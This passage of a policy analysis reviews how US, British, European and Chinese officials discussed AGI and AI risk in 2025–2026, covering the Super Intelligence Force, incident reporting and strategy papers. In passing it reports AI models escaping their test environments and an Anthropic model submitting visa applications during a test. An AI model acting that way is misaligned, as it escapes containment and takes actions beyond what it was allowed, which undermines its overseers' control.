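President Trump has changed how he talks about AI risk faster than he has changed policy. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By the end of the month he had signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg.

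Trump now accepts some precautions, but his remarks in November give little support to a law like the FRONTIER Act. The change in his position should not be credited to strategists. In the weeks between his "hoax" and "guardrails" remarks, he met the heads of the leading companies, and the public learned that several models had escaped their test environments. Either event could have influenced him more than a think tank's report.

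Vice President JD Vance is a clearer case of an official who knew the advice and didn't follow it. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. When the administration presented the accord, he praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

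The administration has also discussed stronger measures. Trump's adviser David Sacks remarked in June 2026 that AI laboratories invite nationalisation, but the government has not nationalised any since.

A presidential memorandum from the same month shows how officials can adopt a policy without adopting the argument for it. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models faster and from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues had recommended using several suppliers as a safeguard against coups, but the memorandum, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, was about "rapid onboarding". It came three months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers. Officials who want several suppliers mainly for speed might give up the safeguard against coups if one company became much faster than the rest.

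### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep America in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

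The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The third comes closest to loss of control. The Force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

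Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord. The Force has already dealt with one incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or "a failure to take responsibility".

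Early reporting is among the most widely supported ideas in the field, and the Force deserves some credit for taking it up. But the experts at the Capitol wanted companies to be able to report problems without fearing an unclear or punitive response, and a company might reasonably worry that an honest report would be used as evidence against it. Stan reports that Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Michael wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

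One solution is a reporting system like the one American pilots have used since 1976. They can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report this way. An AI version would work less well because there are so few frontier developers that investigators could often guess which one had sent a report. Congress, unlike the Force, could still limit how the FTC and the Pentagon use voluntary reports.

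The law also makes Michael a member of the section 1535 committee because he is the under secretary for research and engineering. The committee's report and the Force's deadline are less than two weeks apart, so the two bodies could easily share their work. They could also both rely on the same few officials, in which case Congress would get less independent advice than you would expect from the number of bodies.

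In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) calls Congress unprepared and far from agreement with the president about the government's role. She wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission to advise it, with members from government and the private sector, and cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. That commission had unusual influence. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence within five months of its recommendation.

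The 9/11 commission took 20 months to write its report, so Baird recommends taking some measures at once, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, while the proposed commission studies the harder questions.

### How officials abroad speak of AGI

British leaders were early to discuss superintelligence openly. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The next month his government followed advice to build up public expertise and founded the AI Safety Institute. The institute has lasted, though in February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government hadn't introduced a bill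 by the end of 2025.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a bolder forecast in May 2025. She said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this in 2026. When critics asked for evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, so it was taking its view of AGI directly from companies it regulates. A group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim. By late 2026, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and the forecast looked much better than the evidence the Commission had given for it.

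European law mostly avoids the term AGI. The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models and their systemic risks, so regulators don't have to decide whether a model is AGI. Stan reports that the EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in May 2026. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so neither would do much to restrain a European government that built AGI for its armed forces.

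Chinese statements are harder to interpret because the usual phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing this technology and preventing its risks. American readers could take that as the start of a race to AGI, but Chinese officials may have had chatbots in mind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, which a driver needs before accelerating.

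China's plans for spending and adoption are clearer. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of the relevant uses by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. The experts at the Capitol also concluded that AGI doesn't dominate official Chinese discussion, but they saw signs of growing concern among the elite. They relied on public information, which might not have revealed a secret programme.

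### What analysts make of the results

Mazarr and Agachi wrote in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (November 2025) that Washington was paying relatively little attention to a comprehensive strategy, even after the Action Plan. They distinguished a plan for staying ahead in AI technology from a plan for a country that AI is changing, including its businesses, schools, government and armed forces. They offered six model strategies for such a country and several steps that would make sense under any of them.

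American policy since then hasn't closed the gap they described. Section 1535 covers the Defense Department, and the Force has concentrated on incidents, the accord and a report on risk. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 covers children, creators, free speech and the workforce, among other subjects. Each is a partial plan, and no official has had to explain how they fit together. The administration could reply that its strategy is to let companies lead and to deal with problems as they appear. That is coherent, but officials would still have to decide in advance which problems can wait.

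A second RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), sets a more demanding standard. It argues that people can realise the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives as they come to live alongside it, and if relations between rival powers are stable enough to make this possible. These conditions depend on each other. If Washington expected China to attack American data centres, for example, it would be less willing to slow down and test its models. Section 1535 calls for the Pentagon to study adversaries and prepare defences against them, but it doesn't call for negotiations with them.

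Three weeks after RAND published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Fudan University's centre for global AI governance posted a Chinese translation. Introducing it, Yuan (2026) wrote that the editors were most struck by the paper's basis for cooperation, which is that the United States and China, despite their rivalry, both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". The editors read the paper as an argument about keeping humanity's options open, as well as about the technical problem of making AI do what people want.

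That interest gives American and Chinese researchers something specific to discuss, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, because Yuan is a research assistant and, according to the note, the paper's views belong to its American authors. A shared wish to avoid domination could also push the two governments into a race.

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Republican support for regulation grew to a majority between the two surveys. The respondents were local officials answering questions about AI in general, so their answers can't show what members of the Force or the section 1535 committee think about AGI.
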